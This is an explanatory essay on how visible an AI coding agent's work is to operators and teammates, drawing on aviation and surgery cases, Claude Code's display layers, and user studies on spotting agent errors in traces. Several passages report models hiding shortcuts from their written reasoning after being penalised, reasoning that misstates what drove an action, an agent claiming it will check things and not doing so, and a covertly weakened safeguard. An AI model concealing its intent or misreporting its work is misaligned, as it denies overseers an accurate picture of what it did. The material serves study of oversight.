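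The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that trigger the warning, and it stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

The failure lay in the feedback to the pilots, though engineers could say that much of this equipment worked as designed. The computers correctly rejected the speed readings and disconnected the autopilot. But the pilots then had to take over partway through a task, and had to work out the cause of the problem from the results on the display. An agent's operator is in a similar position when a run stops with a list of failed steps.

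More signals would not necessarily have helped. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning, and BEA thinks the crew may never have picked out the stall warning from the noise. The monitoring pilot read the fault messages aloud, haltingly, which may have distracted his colleague from flying. On the Underground, people chose which words to stress for a colleague who needed them, but the cockpit's alarms and messages arrived regardless of what either pilot was doing.

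The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still near the altitude at which he had left it, but it was falling fast. The copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. According to BEA, he would have had to question them about the sequence of events, and there was no time. He could see the instruments, but he had missed the 90 seconds that would have explained what he saw. The Underground staff's "natural history of the day" guarded against this problem.

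### The flight on the Dakar screen

Controllers on the ground also believed they were following the flight. The control centre in Dakar was testing a new display system that partly replaced the existing one, and some of the controllers on duty had not been trained to use it. BEA concludes that the system encouraged a picture of flight 447 that had no connection with its real position. An undetected formatting error in the flight plan also prevented the satellite link that the aircraft could have used to report its position. With that link, the controller would probably have received an alert as soon as the aircraft lost altitude.

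The Brazilian controller expected Dakar to call if the aircraft failed to make contact. The controller in Dakar was waiting for the next centre on the route to report the aircraft's arrival. Radio contact over that part of the ocean was so unreliable that silence seemed normal to everyone. About six hours passed between the crew's last expected message and the first official alert.

As the screen in Dakar showed, a display of progress derived from a plan can look just like a display of the work itself, and it is most likely to mislead when the work has stopped. Some of the crew's colleagues had a display and others had a radio, but nothing they had would have looked or sounded different when the aircraft was lost.

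### Robotic surgery

In open surgery, a resident, or trainee surgeon, helps a senior surgeon at the operating table and does more of the operation as the years go by. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and needs much less help. Others can watch the operation on a screen, through a camera inside the patient.

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) compares how residents learned in open and robotic surgery. Beane spent two years observing surgery at five sites, then interviewed people about learning at 13 leading teaching hospitals in the United States. In open surgery, residents learned well through the approved method of gradually taking a larger part. In robotic surgery, their role was so limited that this method failed most of them.

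Beane puts the difference at "ten to twenty times less practice" in an article by UC Santa Barbara, his university. The figure is for practice, so it does not imply that residents training in robotic surgery were ten times less skilled. The gap in the opportunity to learn is still very large, and it affects many people, since surgeons in the United States used robots in more than 693,000 operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012.

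A few residents became competent anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic technique early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed away from real operations, for instance on simulators, and took on robotic work near the limit of their ability with little supervision. These methods went against the profession's norms, so residents kept quiet about them. All the residents could watch operations, but the successful ones got more hands-on practice.

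This conflicts with a simple reading of Hutchins, whose novices had real jobs to do while they listened to others doing theirs. With the robot, a resident could have an excellent view of the operation on the screen without having any part in it.

A gap of ten to twenty times in practice is a simpler explanation for the residents' trouble learning than a narrower view of the surgeon's work, and the residents who succeeded did so by getting more practice. But Beane's comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations, because the robot changed both practice and what residents could see. A defender of Hutchins could argue that the resident's view had narrowed. The screen shows what the instruments do, but a bystander can hardly follow the surgeon's hands on the console controls, just as a sailor can hardly follow someone else's work on a calculator.

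### Where the cases agree and where they conflict

In most of these workplaces, people had learned about each other's work as a by-product of doing their own. Nobody had designed the doctor's hint in the margin or the controller's mutter as communication, so neither would have appeared in a list of requirements for a new system. This helps explain how designers could remove them without deciding to. It also suggests that asking people what information they need will miss some of what they use.

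The cases conflict over how much a common view helps. Martin and Heath's group both emphasise shared displays. But Heath and colleagues also report a study by Lucy Suchman, Charles and Marjorie Goodwin and others at an airport, where staff in different jobs looked at the same camera pictures and drew different but compatible conclusions, each suited to their own task. The airline functioned without anybody having a complete overview. A team may therefore need overlapping views more than a single complete one, provided each person knows enough about neighbouring jobs to interpret what they see.

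The sharper conflict is between coordination and learning. The information assistant on the Underground gained a great deal from overhearing the controller because the assistant already knew the work and had an announcement to make. The residents watched far more skilled people but had no comparable task of their own, and most of them learned too little. The same open screen can therefore help experienced colleagues coordinate without teaching novices enough. A junior developer watching an agent's work live could likewise learn too little unless the team also leaves them something to do.

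## What can be seen of an agent's work: inspection of the systems themselves

Heath and Luff had to film a control room to find out who could see and hear what. For an AI agent, anyone can learn much of this from the vendor's documentation, the settings, and the files the scaffold leaves on the computer. This kind of inspection shows what a person could see of a run, but not whether people look.

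Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic documents its display in detail. Many developers use it in a terminal, a text-only window, and this version has the narrowest display.

### One session, layer by layer

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which a developer asks for a fix to a login bug. It lists each piece of text that enters the model's window, with an illustrative size and a label for how much of it appears on the developer's screen.

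Before the developer types anything, the context window holds about 7,850 tokens. The largest items are the system instructions (4,200 tokens), the project's standing instructions (1,800) and the agent's notes from earlier sessions (680). The terminal shows none of this. The developer's request adds 45 tokens. The agent then reads four files. For the first, the screen shows a line such as "Read auth.ts", while the model receives 2,400 tokens of code. The agent searches the project, explains the bug, edits two files, runs the tests and reports that they all pass.

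By then the window holds about 19,700 tokens. By Anthropic's labels, the developer has seen 11% of that text in full: the request, the explanation, the two edits and the final message. Another 48% appeared only as one-line mentions, and 41% did not appear at all. Counting reasoning text, which has no entry in the timeline, would make the visible share smaller.

The 11% is a sensible selection because it includes everything the agent changed. But if the agent misread a file, the evidence is in the 48% that the developer saw only as file names.

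The table shows who can see each layer of a run in the Claude Code terminal in late 2026, with default settings.

| Layer | Operator, by default | Operator, on request | Teammate, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Nothing | How much of the window they take up | Nothing |
| Files and memory loaded at the start | Nothing | A list of what loaded, and the files themselves | Shared project instructions, but not the agent's own notes |
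| Raw reasoning text | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reasoning summary | A collapsed stub | Yes, after a change of setting | Only if the operator had changed the setting before the run |
| Tool calls | One line each, but edits in full | Details in the verbose view or the saved transcript | If the operator shares the transcript |
| Tool results | A brief mention, such as the number of tests passed | The full text, in the saved transcript | If the operator shares the transcript |
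| Subagent transcripts | A notice, then a brief result | Yes, from the task list or saved files | If the operator passes on the separate files |
| Text dropped by compression | A one-line notice | The original messages, by scrolling up in a cloud session | Depends on how the operator shares the session |
| Changed files | Each edit as it happens | A full comparison with the earlier version | Yes, once they are in the shared project |
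| Final report | In full | In full | If the operator passes it on |

Without the operator's help, a teammate can get only one complete row, the changed files. The operator can get most of the others, but has to know that they exist and ask for them.

### Layers that hide more than they seem to

The system instructions affect how much the operator sees in other layers. Zechner (2025), in *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, compared successive versions of Claude Code's hidden instructions. An early version instructed the model to explain what any non-trivial command did and why it was running it, especially if the command would change the user's system. A later version dropped this instruction. A developer would have noticed, at most, that the agent wrote less.

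Changes to this layer can also affect the quality of the work. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic found several causes, including a change to the instructions, which it reversed on 20 April. Each change had affected different users at different times, so the decline looked vague and inconsistent, and the company's own tests did not reproduce it at first. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that the episode lasted seven weeks and that users assumed the problem was their own. They could not have learned otherwise from what was on the screen.

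Reasoning text is the least accessible layer. Claude Code can show summaries of the model's reasoning, but this setting is off by default and the operator sees only a collapsed stub, according to *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's settings reference. *Settings Best Practice*, another copy, adds that hiding the text does not change what the model generates. The saved transcript also lacks the reasoning, according to the notes in *Claude Code Configuration*, so people who analyse transcripts may wrongly conclude that the model has started to reason less. An operator can read the reasoning after a run has gone wrong only if the setting was turned on before the run started.

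When a conversation is compressed, the operator sees a one-line notice, "Conversation compacted", but not the summary that replaces the conversation. In Anthropic's simulation, a summary of about 1,700 tokens replaces about 14,400 tokens of conversation and omits the full tool results and intermediate reasoning. According to Anthropic, a saved session starts at the notice when the operator reopens it. In a cloud session, which runs on a remote server, however, the operator can still scroll up to the original messages. Since October 2026, some versions of the scaffold have summarised conversations of more than 200,000 tokens when the operator leaves them idle, and may continue from that summary when the operator returns.

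Even the list of changed files on screen can be incomplete. Until the agent uploads its work, the list in a cloud session includes the agent's own edits but not changes made by commands it ran, such as a code formatter. After an upload, it includes what the agent uploaded but not its later changes. The operator can see the missing changes by asking the agent to upload them, but first has to suspect that something is missing.

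Ordinary code writes the transcript of a run as events happen, while the model generates the final report afterwards. In *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, Massey (2025) describes instructing Claude Code to keep a transcript of its own sessions. The model often failed to write one, or wrote summaries instead. After giving up, Massey discovered that the scaffold had been saving a complete transcript all along. An operator who wants to know what happened should therefore check the scaffold's log before asking the model.

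Other products differ in what they show. In Codex, part of what remains after compression is encrypted. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shows the task's progress and what the agent is doing, which suits people who could not make use of a list of commands.

### The display shrinks, and users object

In early 2026, Claude Code stopped listing the files it read and the patterns it searched for, and showed counts instead, such as "Read 3 files". Boris, from the Claude Code team, defended the change in February on the programmers' forum Hacker News. When the product first came out, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. A newer model often ran for minutes, hours or days, and generated far more output than a terminal could comfortably display. Boris wanted to show the most relevant information first and let users open the rest. The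 team had tried the condensed view internally for more than a month, and Boris reported that most users preferred it.

The people who objected had used the file names to catch mistakes. One had often noticed the agent reading the wrong files, interrupted it and supplied the missing context. Another, a chief technology officer, said that in a large business, many files containing the word "payment" may belong to unrelated parts of the company, and that the agent went to the wrong part about once a day. The officer could check by glancing at the file names in the first three seconds, then move on to another task. Someone else asked what use it was to know that the agent had read two files.

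That last question shows why a count of files is much less useful than their names. One of Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for detecting an error is an expectation of the correct outcome. A developer who knows the project expects the agent to open certain files, and can compare the names with that expectation. Few people have any expectation about the number of files, so a wrong choice of files looks the same as a right one in a count.

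The change was much harder on one user, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, who uses a screen reader (software that reads a screen aloud) and could not skim. The file names had given a usable level of detail. Now the condensed view gave too little information, and in the detailed view the screen reader read out reasoning, subagent transcripts and whole files line by line.

Boris's team responded by changing the detailed view, called verbose mode, so that it showed the file names without most of the other output. Several users complained that they did not want something called verbose mode or that they had trouble keeping their place in it. By April, according to *Claude Code Digest* (2026), the team had separated the keyboard shortcut for the detailed transcript from the command that switches between views.

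A forum thread attracts people with a grievance, so it cannot show how many users missed the file names. Boris also gave no figures to support the claim that most users preferred the new view. One commenter wanted to go further and hide all the code. The thread is better evidence that the file names let a person correct the agent with little effort at the start, before it had done much work on the wrong thing.

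Similar complaints about reasoning text followed. At workshops in London in May, some of Anthropic's customers felt pushed out of programming as they watched agents write code for hours or days, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. They pointed out that recent versions no longer displayed the agent's reasoning as it worked. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, defended the system as "incredibly secure". That defence addresses concerns about accidents and attacks, but not the feeling of being shut out of the work.

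Some later changes widened the view again. Anthropic's list of changes for autumn 2026 includes a way to reopen subagents that finished earlier in a session, even after a restart. Another added a notice for when an automatic safety check returned no answer about a subagent's action, which previously showed nothing in the main view. The scaffold also stopped letting operators approve certain blocked actions they could not read in full, for example because the terminal window was too short.

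### What a teammate can open later

A transcript sits on the operator's own computer by default, so a teammate needs the operator's help to read it. The operator can export a readable copy with one command, but has good reason to hesitate, because transcripts are unencrypted and include any password that a tool reads from a file or a command prints. Claude Code also deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days by default, and main transcripts expire as well. If a teammate finds a strange piece of code three months later, the record of how it was written may be gone.

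Claude Code can link a session to a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared project. Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* describes how a developer can reopen the conversation behind a change by giving the pull request's number. This is useful to the operator, but the link is in the session files, so a reviewer who opens the pull request on another computer cannot follow it.

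Several products try to close this gap by making sessions readable to others:

- Kurrent's *Visibility & sharing* describes a tool that makes a session readable by default to everyone in the organisation that owns the code. The operator can make a session private.
- In SpecStory's *Share a session*, the operator creates a link that anyone can open. The operator can rename, hide or delete exchanges first, and later work in the same session may appear under the same link.
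- OpenCode, another coding agent, can publish the complete conversation behind a link, which works until the operator withdraws it. A team can also switch sharing off for a whole project, according to the guide Learn OpenCode.
- Warp, a terminal program, lets teammates watch a session live. In Warp's *Session Sharing*, they see each command and its output, and can ask for control.

The default sharing setting matters more than the number of sharing options. On Hutchins's ship, the timer overheard the plotter without asking permission and without the plotter deciding that the moment was worth sharing. Kurrent's default lets teammates come across a session in a similar way. A link that the operator has to create serves people who already know that something interesting happened.

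Hiding exchanges creates another difference. An operator with a reputation to protect might well remove the two failed attempts before sharing the third. A novice would then miss the part that Seifert and Hutchins thought most instructive. But an operator who cannot hide anything may prefer not to share at all.

With another Anthropic feature, an agent can publish a web page about its work, called an artifact, and update it as the work goes on. Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts* describes a team that follows an investigation on such a page without having to ask what the agent found. Artifacts are private until their author shares them. At first, only members of the author's organisation could view a shared artifact, but Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts* now also describes a public link. These pages can help a team coordinate, much as a shared display does in a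 control room. But the agent composes the page, so viewers see an account of the run and could miss an error that the agent missed too.

Warp's live view resembles a ship's bridge, but a teammate still has to open a link. Teammates can see the work with less effort when people use the agent in a shared place. The software developer Simon Willison, in notes on an interview with Anthropic staff, attributes part of the company's success to working in the open internally. Employees put requests to Claude in Slack channels, where colleagues can see the requests and Claude's responses without either side planning to share them. This is one observer's impression of one company, with no comparison to support it.

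Teammates can only ask for a trace if they know that an agent did the work. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the leak revealed that AI tools conceal their part in work they help to produce. A reviewer who assumes a human colleague wrote such work will look for the mistakes a human would make. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper on how governments and companies could keep track of agents, proposes identifiers that mark an agent's actions as its own, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper is about accountability across society, but identifiers would also help teammates.

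### How long it takes to read a run

Suppose a run generates 150,000 tokens of text, counting each piece once. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 112,000 words. At 250 words a minute, it would take about seven and a half hours to read, while the run itself may take 20 minutes.

A person who read continuously while the agent worked would get through 5,000 words, less than 5% of the total. The estimate is rough because much of the text is code, error messages and search results, which people skim in some places and study slowly in others. But even someone who read five times as fast would need an hour and a half to read it all.

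The problem grows with the team. If five developers each start four such runs a day, reading them in full would take 150 hours a day, and the developers have perhaps 40 working hours between them. Records also pile up. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* reports that one developer's computer held 365,825 records of Claude Code sessions in 2,970 files. At one second per record, glancing at them all would take more than 100 hours.

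Nobody can watch an agent the way a supervisor watches a bearing taker. A bearing takes a few seconds to say, and its three digits are all the rest of the team needs. An agent's equivalent would be a few lines chosen because someone could act on them, and the file names in the first seconds of a run seem to have been a good example. Full logs are a poor substitute. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which developers found raw execution logs too wordy for diagnosing failures. The paper's own system draws a finished run as a diagram of connected steps. Experiments can test whether such aids help people find errors.

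Permission prompts are the other common way to make people look at selected steps. The scaffold stops before an action and waits for the operator's approval. Wu told Willison that in the early days of Claude Code she read every prompt very carefully and often refused, asking whether the agent had checked this file or that one. Careful reading was feasible when an agent worked for half a minute at a time. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls per request could produce 200 prompts, which would take 50 minutes to review at 15 seconds each.

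### Whether the text shows what drove the action

A trace is good evidence of what an agent did. The scaffold carries out a tool call by reading its text, so the command in the log is the command that ran. There are exceptions, for example when a command starts another program whose effects the log does not list, but these are ordinary problems that engineers know how to investigate.

Evidence about why the agent did something is much weaker. Its reasoning text can influence later steps because it stays in the context window, but the computation behind each step is numerical and isn't recorded in words. A model can reach a result without writing down how, or write plausible steps that had little to do with the result.

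For example, an agent might skip a failing test and write in its reasoning text that the test is out of date. The real cause might be a line about avoiding slow tests, saved in its memory file a month earlier. The operator could check by deleting the line and repeating the run, but one repetition would prove little because the same request can lead to different runs. If the agent skipped the test in eight of ten runs with the line and one of ten without it, the line almost certainly mattered, whatever the reasoning text contained. Few teams have time to do this for one decision, let alone for every decision in a run.

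The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. If so, the gap between what models write and what they compute could widen as models improve in general, without any developer intending it.

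Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which engineers meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who relied on the reasoning text would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers had earlier applied such a penalty on purpose, and *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalised model kept cheating but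 learned to hide its intent.

Reasoning text is still worth reading. If it mentions a shortcut or a wrong assumption, the operator has a good reason to step in, but if it mentions nothing suspicious, the operator has learned little. One of the users who objected to Claude Code's new display had often seen the model write that it needed to look into several things and then not do so. Such mismatches make reasoning text a poor explanation of the model's actions, but reading it let the user notice them, interrupt, and insist that the model follow through.

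A summary of an agent's reasoning is further removed from its work than the reasoning itself. It can leave out a half-sentence that would have alerted an expert, and the operator cannot compare it with the original. Family doctors had a similar problem when formal entries replaced handwritten notes, but they could still look at the old cards.

Some causes lie outside the scaffold. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that would identify requests to help develop rival advanced models and make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days, Anthropic apologised and promised to make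 the safeguard visible, in a statement quoted by Willison. The case shows the limit of a trace, because an operator could have read every token of an affected run and seen only that the agent performed unusually badly.

### State spread over several agents

When a run uses subagents, no single context window contains all the work. In Anthropic's simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420. Its context window also holds almost 4,000 tokens of instructions, including a task description written by the main agent. The operator does not see this description in the terminal, so it may have changed the meaning of the operator's request without anyone noticing.

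In Claude Code, subagents can start other subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. By default, up to 20 can run at once, usually in the background while the operator does something else. The main agent receives only the top layer's summaries. If every layer condensed its material by a factor of about 14.5, as the simulated subagent did, then 6,100 tokens read in the lowest layer would account for about two tokens of the report that reached the main agent. Real reports will vary, but a detail found in the lowest layer has to be included in three successive summaries to reach the main agent, each written without information about which details the operator cares about.

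The scaffold keeps the layers' transcripts as separate files, and the terminal can display running subagents as a tree. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* also describes a screen that shows what every session is doing and which ones need the operator's input. These tools show an operator each agent's progress. But to learn whether two subagents made incompatible assumptions, the operator would have to open both transcripts and remember one while reading the other. On the ship, the plotter could see such a conflict at a glance because all three lines were on one chart.

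Subagents can also bring in text that no person on the team has seen, such as web pages. Claude Code scans each subagent's report for text that imitates the scaffold's messages and marks any such text before the main agent reads the report. The scan matches patterns and does not judge whether the content is malicious, so Anthropic does not present it as a replacement for restricting what a subagent can access.

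Even less is visible when agents from different organisations deal with each other, for example when a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, warn that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls cover. Each company may have a full trace of its own agent but only the messages from the other company's agent.

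### Alternatives that never reach the screen

An agent's attempts and its unexplored options leave very different records. If an agent tries two repairs, abandons them and keeps a third, the tool calls in the trace show all three, but the changed files show only the third. A teammate with the trace can at least reconstruct the abandoned attempts.

An option that the agent never tried may leave no record to inspect. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, argue that agents can explore many possible actions while the person sees only the path the agent proposes. In their example, a travel agent program suggests a flight with a one-hour connection. The user sees that it is cheap and approves it, without knowing that the connection carries a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight would avoid the risk for another $50, or that flying to a different airport was possible.

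He and Lim call for interfaces that display several possible futures, with their risks, before the person decides. This would help with Seifert and Hutchins's fourth condition, a useful perspective, because a person who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with. He and Lim describe a concept and report no test of it. They also acknowledge that a language model's predictions may be wrong or too optimistic, and that comparing several futures takes effort.

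Some agents search through a tree of possible actions, which a designer could put on the screen. An agent running the simple loop usually generates one next action, and the alternatives exist only as probabilities inside the computation. If the operator later asks what else the agent considered, the model will generate a new list rather than retrieve a record. The list may include the better flight, but the operator cannot learn from it why the agent passed that flight over.

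## Experiments on finding an agent's errors from its trace

People can miss an agent's mistake even when its trace contains all the evidence. Experiments can measure how often people find such mistakes, because the researchers know beforehand whether the agent's answer is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies on the same agent, with twelve people in each.

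### The browser agent and its trace

The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for its user. *Magentic-UI* (2025), from Microsoft Research, presents it as an open-source prototype for studying how people can oversee agents. The user types a task and can edit the plan the agent drafts. The agent then clicks through websites and can run code and work with files. The user can take over the browser at any time, and the agent asks for approval before doing anything it can't undo.

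The trace has two panels. One lists the task, the steps of the plan, each action, and a summary of each group of actions in text. The other shows the browser live during the run and keeps screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The trace ends with a final answer and a summary of the process. This interface shows much more than Claude Code's terminal does by default, so it is a good test of whether showing people more is enough for them to find the agent's errors.

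### Three tasks at once

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at the same time, much as people leave agents working in the background. One was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in an online basket. Another was to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website. The third was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year.

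Participants could edit the plan, step in, or try again. The researchers then checked the results by hand, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. Together, each participant and the agent got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations wrong, for a total of 16 wrong results out of 31.

The mistakes were small. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log recorded three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket on the website contained only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. In the aquarium task, it failed to find the youth price six times and used an estimate instead, which three participants noticed.

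The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On a shared ship's bridge, people routinely catch errors by happening to see them.

These counts measure the finished work, not what participants noticed. A participant who spotted the estimated price but couldn't find the real one still got a wrong result. Others noticed a problem and let it pass, including one who saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the twelve participants found parts of the trace too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

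### Three ways to shorten a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next designed three summaries and showed each one beside the full trace:

- The flowchart had a box for each important action and arrows for their order.
- The citation display was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- The specification display mostly ignored the order of events. It had a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet, and a list of assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wanted no guest passes.

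Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

| Display | Right judgements on wrong answers | Right judgements on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
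| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification display, but each display had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also took longest with the specification display. They liked the full Magentic-UI trace least of the four, but the eight who ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

### Why a reasonable process reassured people

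Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable (six of twelve). One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A sensible plan can still lead to a wrong answer. For the aquarium, the plan is to find the prices of the two kinds of ticket, multiply, and subtract. A run with an estimated youth price follows that plan as closely as a run with the real one, and a flowchart of the main steps looks almost the same for both.

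A process that looks reasonable can be weak evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all answers are correct, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the correct runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Someone who sees a reasonable process should then put the probability that the answer is correct at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. That is only slightly above the 50% they started with, but they may feel that they have checked the answer.

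Several participants still found errors by looking at the process, including one who noticed that the agent had skipped a criterion. People also felt lost without it. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification display, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

Screenshots reassured people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see evidence for every criterion they thought of. In the third study, many checked whatever was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, which can be correct even when a price is wrong, and missed an error elsewhere.

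Experiments on single answers from language models support the same conclusion. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted about 65% of its answers, and 42% of the accepted answers were wrong. Among people who saw a summary of the reasoning, 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. False trust was lowest when people saw points both for and against the answer.

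In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants agreed with the AI more often when they could see its reasoning (in about 81.5% of cases instead of 77.3%), even though they had been told that it lacked a crucial piece of information. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors to detect in a chain of reasoning. Many of Magentic-UI's mistakes were omissions, such as not reading part of a page.

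### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of their designs, keeping the full trace and adding the lists of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant lines and screenshots. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with a copy of the old one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, had about five minutes per answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

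The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the individual results spread:

g = J × (average with the new display − average with the old display) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

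For example, when people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old one, a difference of −41.2 seconds. Dividing this by the combined standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives −0.67. Multiplying by J, which is about 0.97 for 26 judgements in all, gives a g of −0.65. The minus sign means that people took less time with the new display.

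For accuracy, g was only 0.18. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published averages imply that the new display did not help people catch more errors, since they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement came from the correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

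Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8, compared with 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers made the annotations by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met had a green tick beside it. A team using such a display might approve work more quickly and with fewer doubts, without reducing the number of errors in it.

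### What twelve people can show

The researchers acknowledge that the third study's numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display might have made people anywhere from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower at rejecting a wrong answer. The interval for accuracy, from −0.52 to 0.94, is consistent with anything from a medium-sized loss to a large improvement. The interval for confidence in missed errors, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

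The speed result also covers only the cases where people succeeded. The display could have affected who succeeded and on which tasks, so the two groups of 13 judgements may not be comparable. Across all judgements, the gain in speed was smaller (g = −0.29).

A study in which twelve people each try both displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Even the tie, with 13 of 24 errors caught on each display, is weak evidence that the display does not help. If the display raised the share of errors caught from 54% to 70%, a sample of this size would still show no improvement about one time in six.

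A study with twelve participants is likely to reveal a common problem. If one user in five makes a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of twelve will make it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. So we can be confident that people accept wrong answers because the process looks reasonable, but we don't know how often this happens outside the study. The participants all worked at one large technology company and had some experience with agents, and the researchers had asked them to check.

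### Displays that helped people find errors

Other experiments found larger gains. Wu and colleagues tested their diagram of a finished run on 20 people who used agents at least weekly. Participants judged whether the agent had completed office tasks correctly. They always had the prompt, a progress checklist and the final output, and in some sessions they could also open the diagram and inspect the inputs and outputs of each step. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

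The benefit depended on the error:

| Error in the run | Right without the diagram | Right with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the articles to post with the articles to file | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt omitted a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but did not use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

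When the mistake changed the structure of the run, people could see it in the diagram. One participant noticed two branches leading to two sheets and realised there should be a third. But a diagram of the steps would not show that a place named on a CV does not exist.

Accuracy also varied with how people used the evidence. Those who compared different sources, such as the prompt with the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who checked only the output were right in one of ten. But people chose how to check, so the difference may partly reflect more careful people choosing to compare sources.

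Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted every run would have got a perfect score. The study therefore cannot show whether the diagram also makes people reject good work. Its baseline was a checklist and an output, not a full trace, so the result does not contradict the tie in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) drew each run of a coding agent as a tree, with branches for subagents and failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about real traces, half with the tree and half with the ordinary log of the coding agent OpenCode. With the tree, they got 95% right, compared with 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

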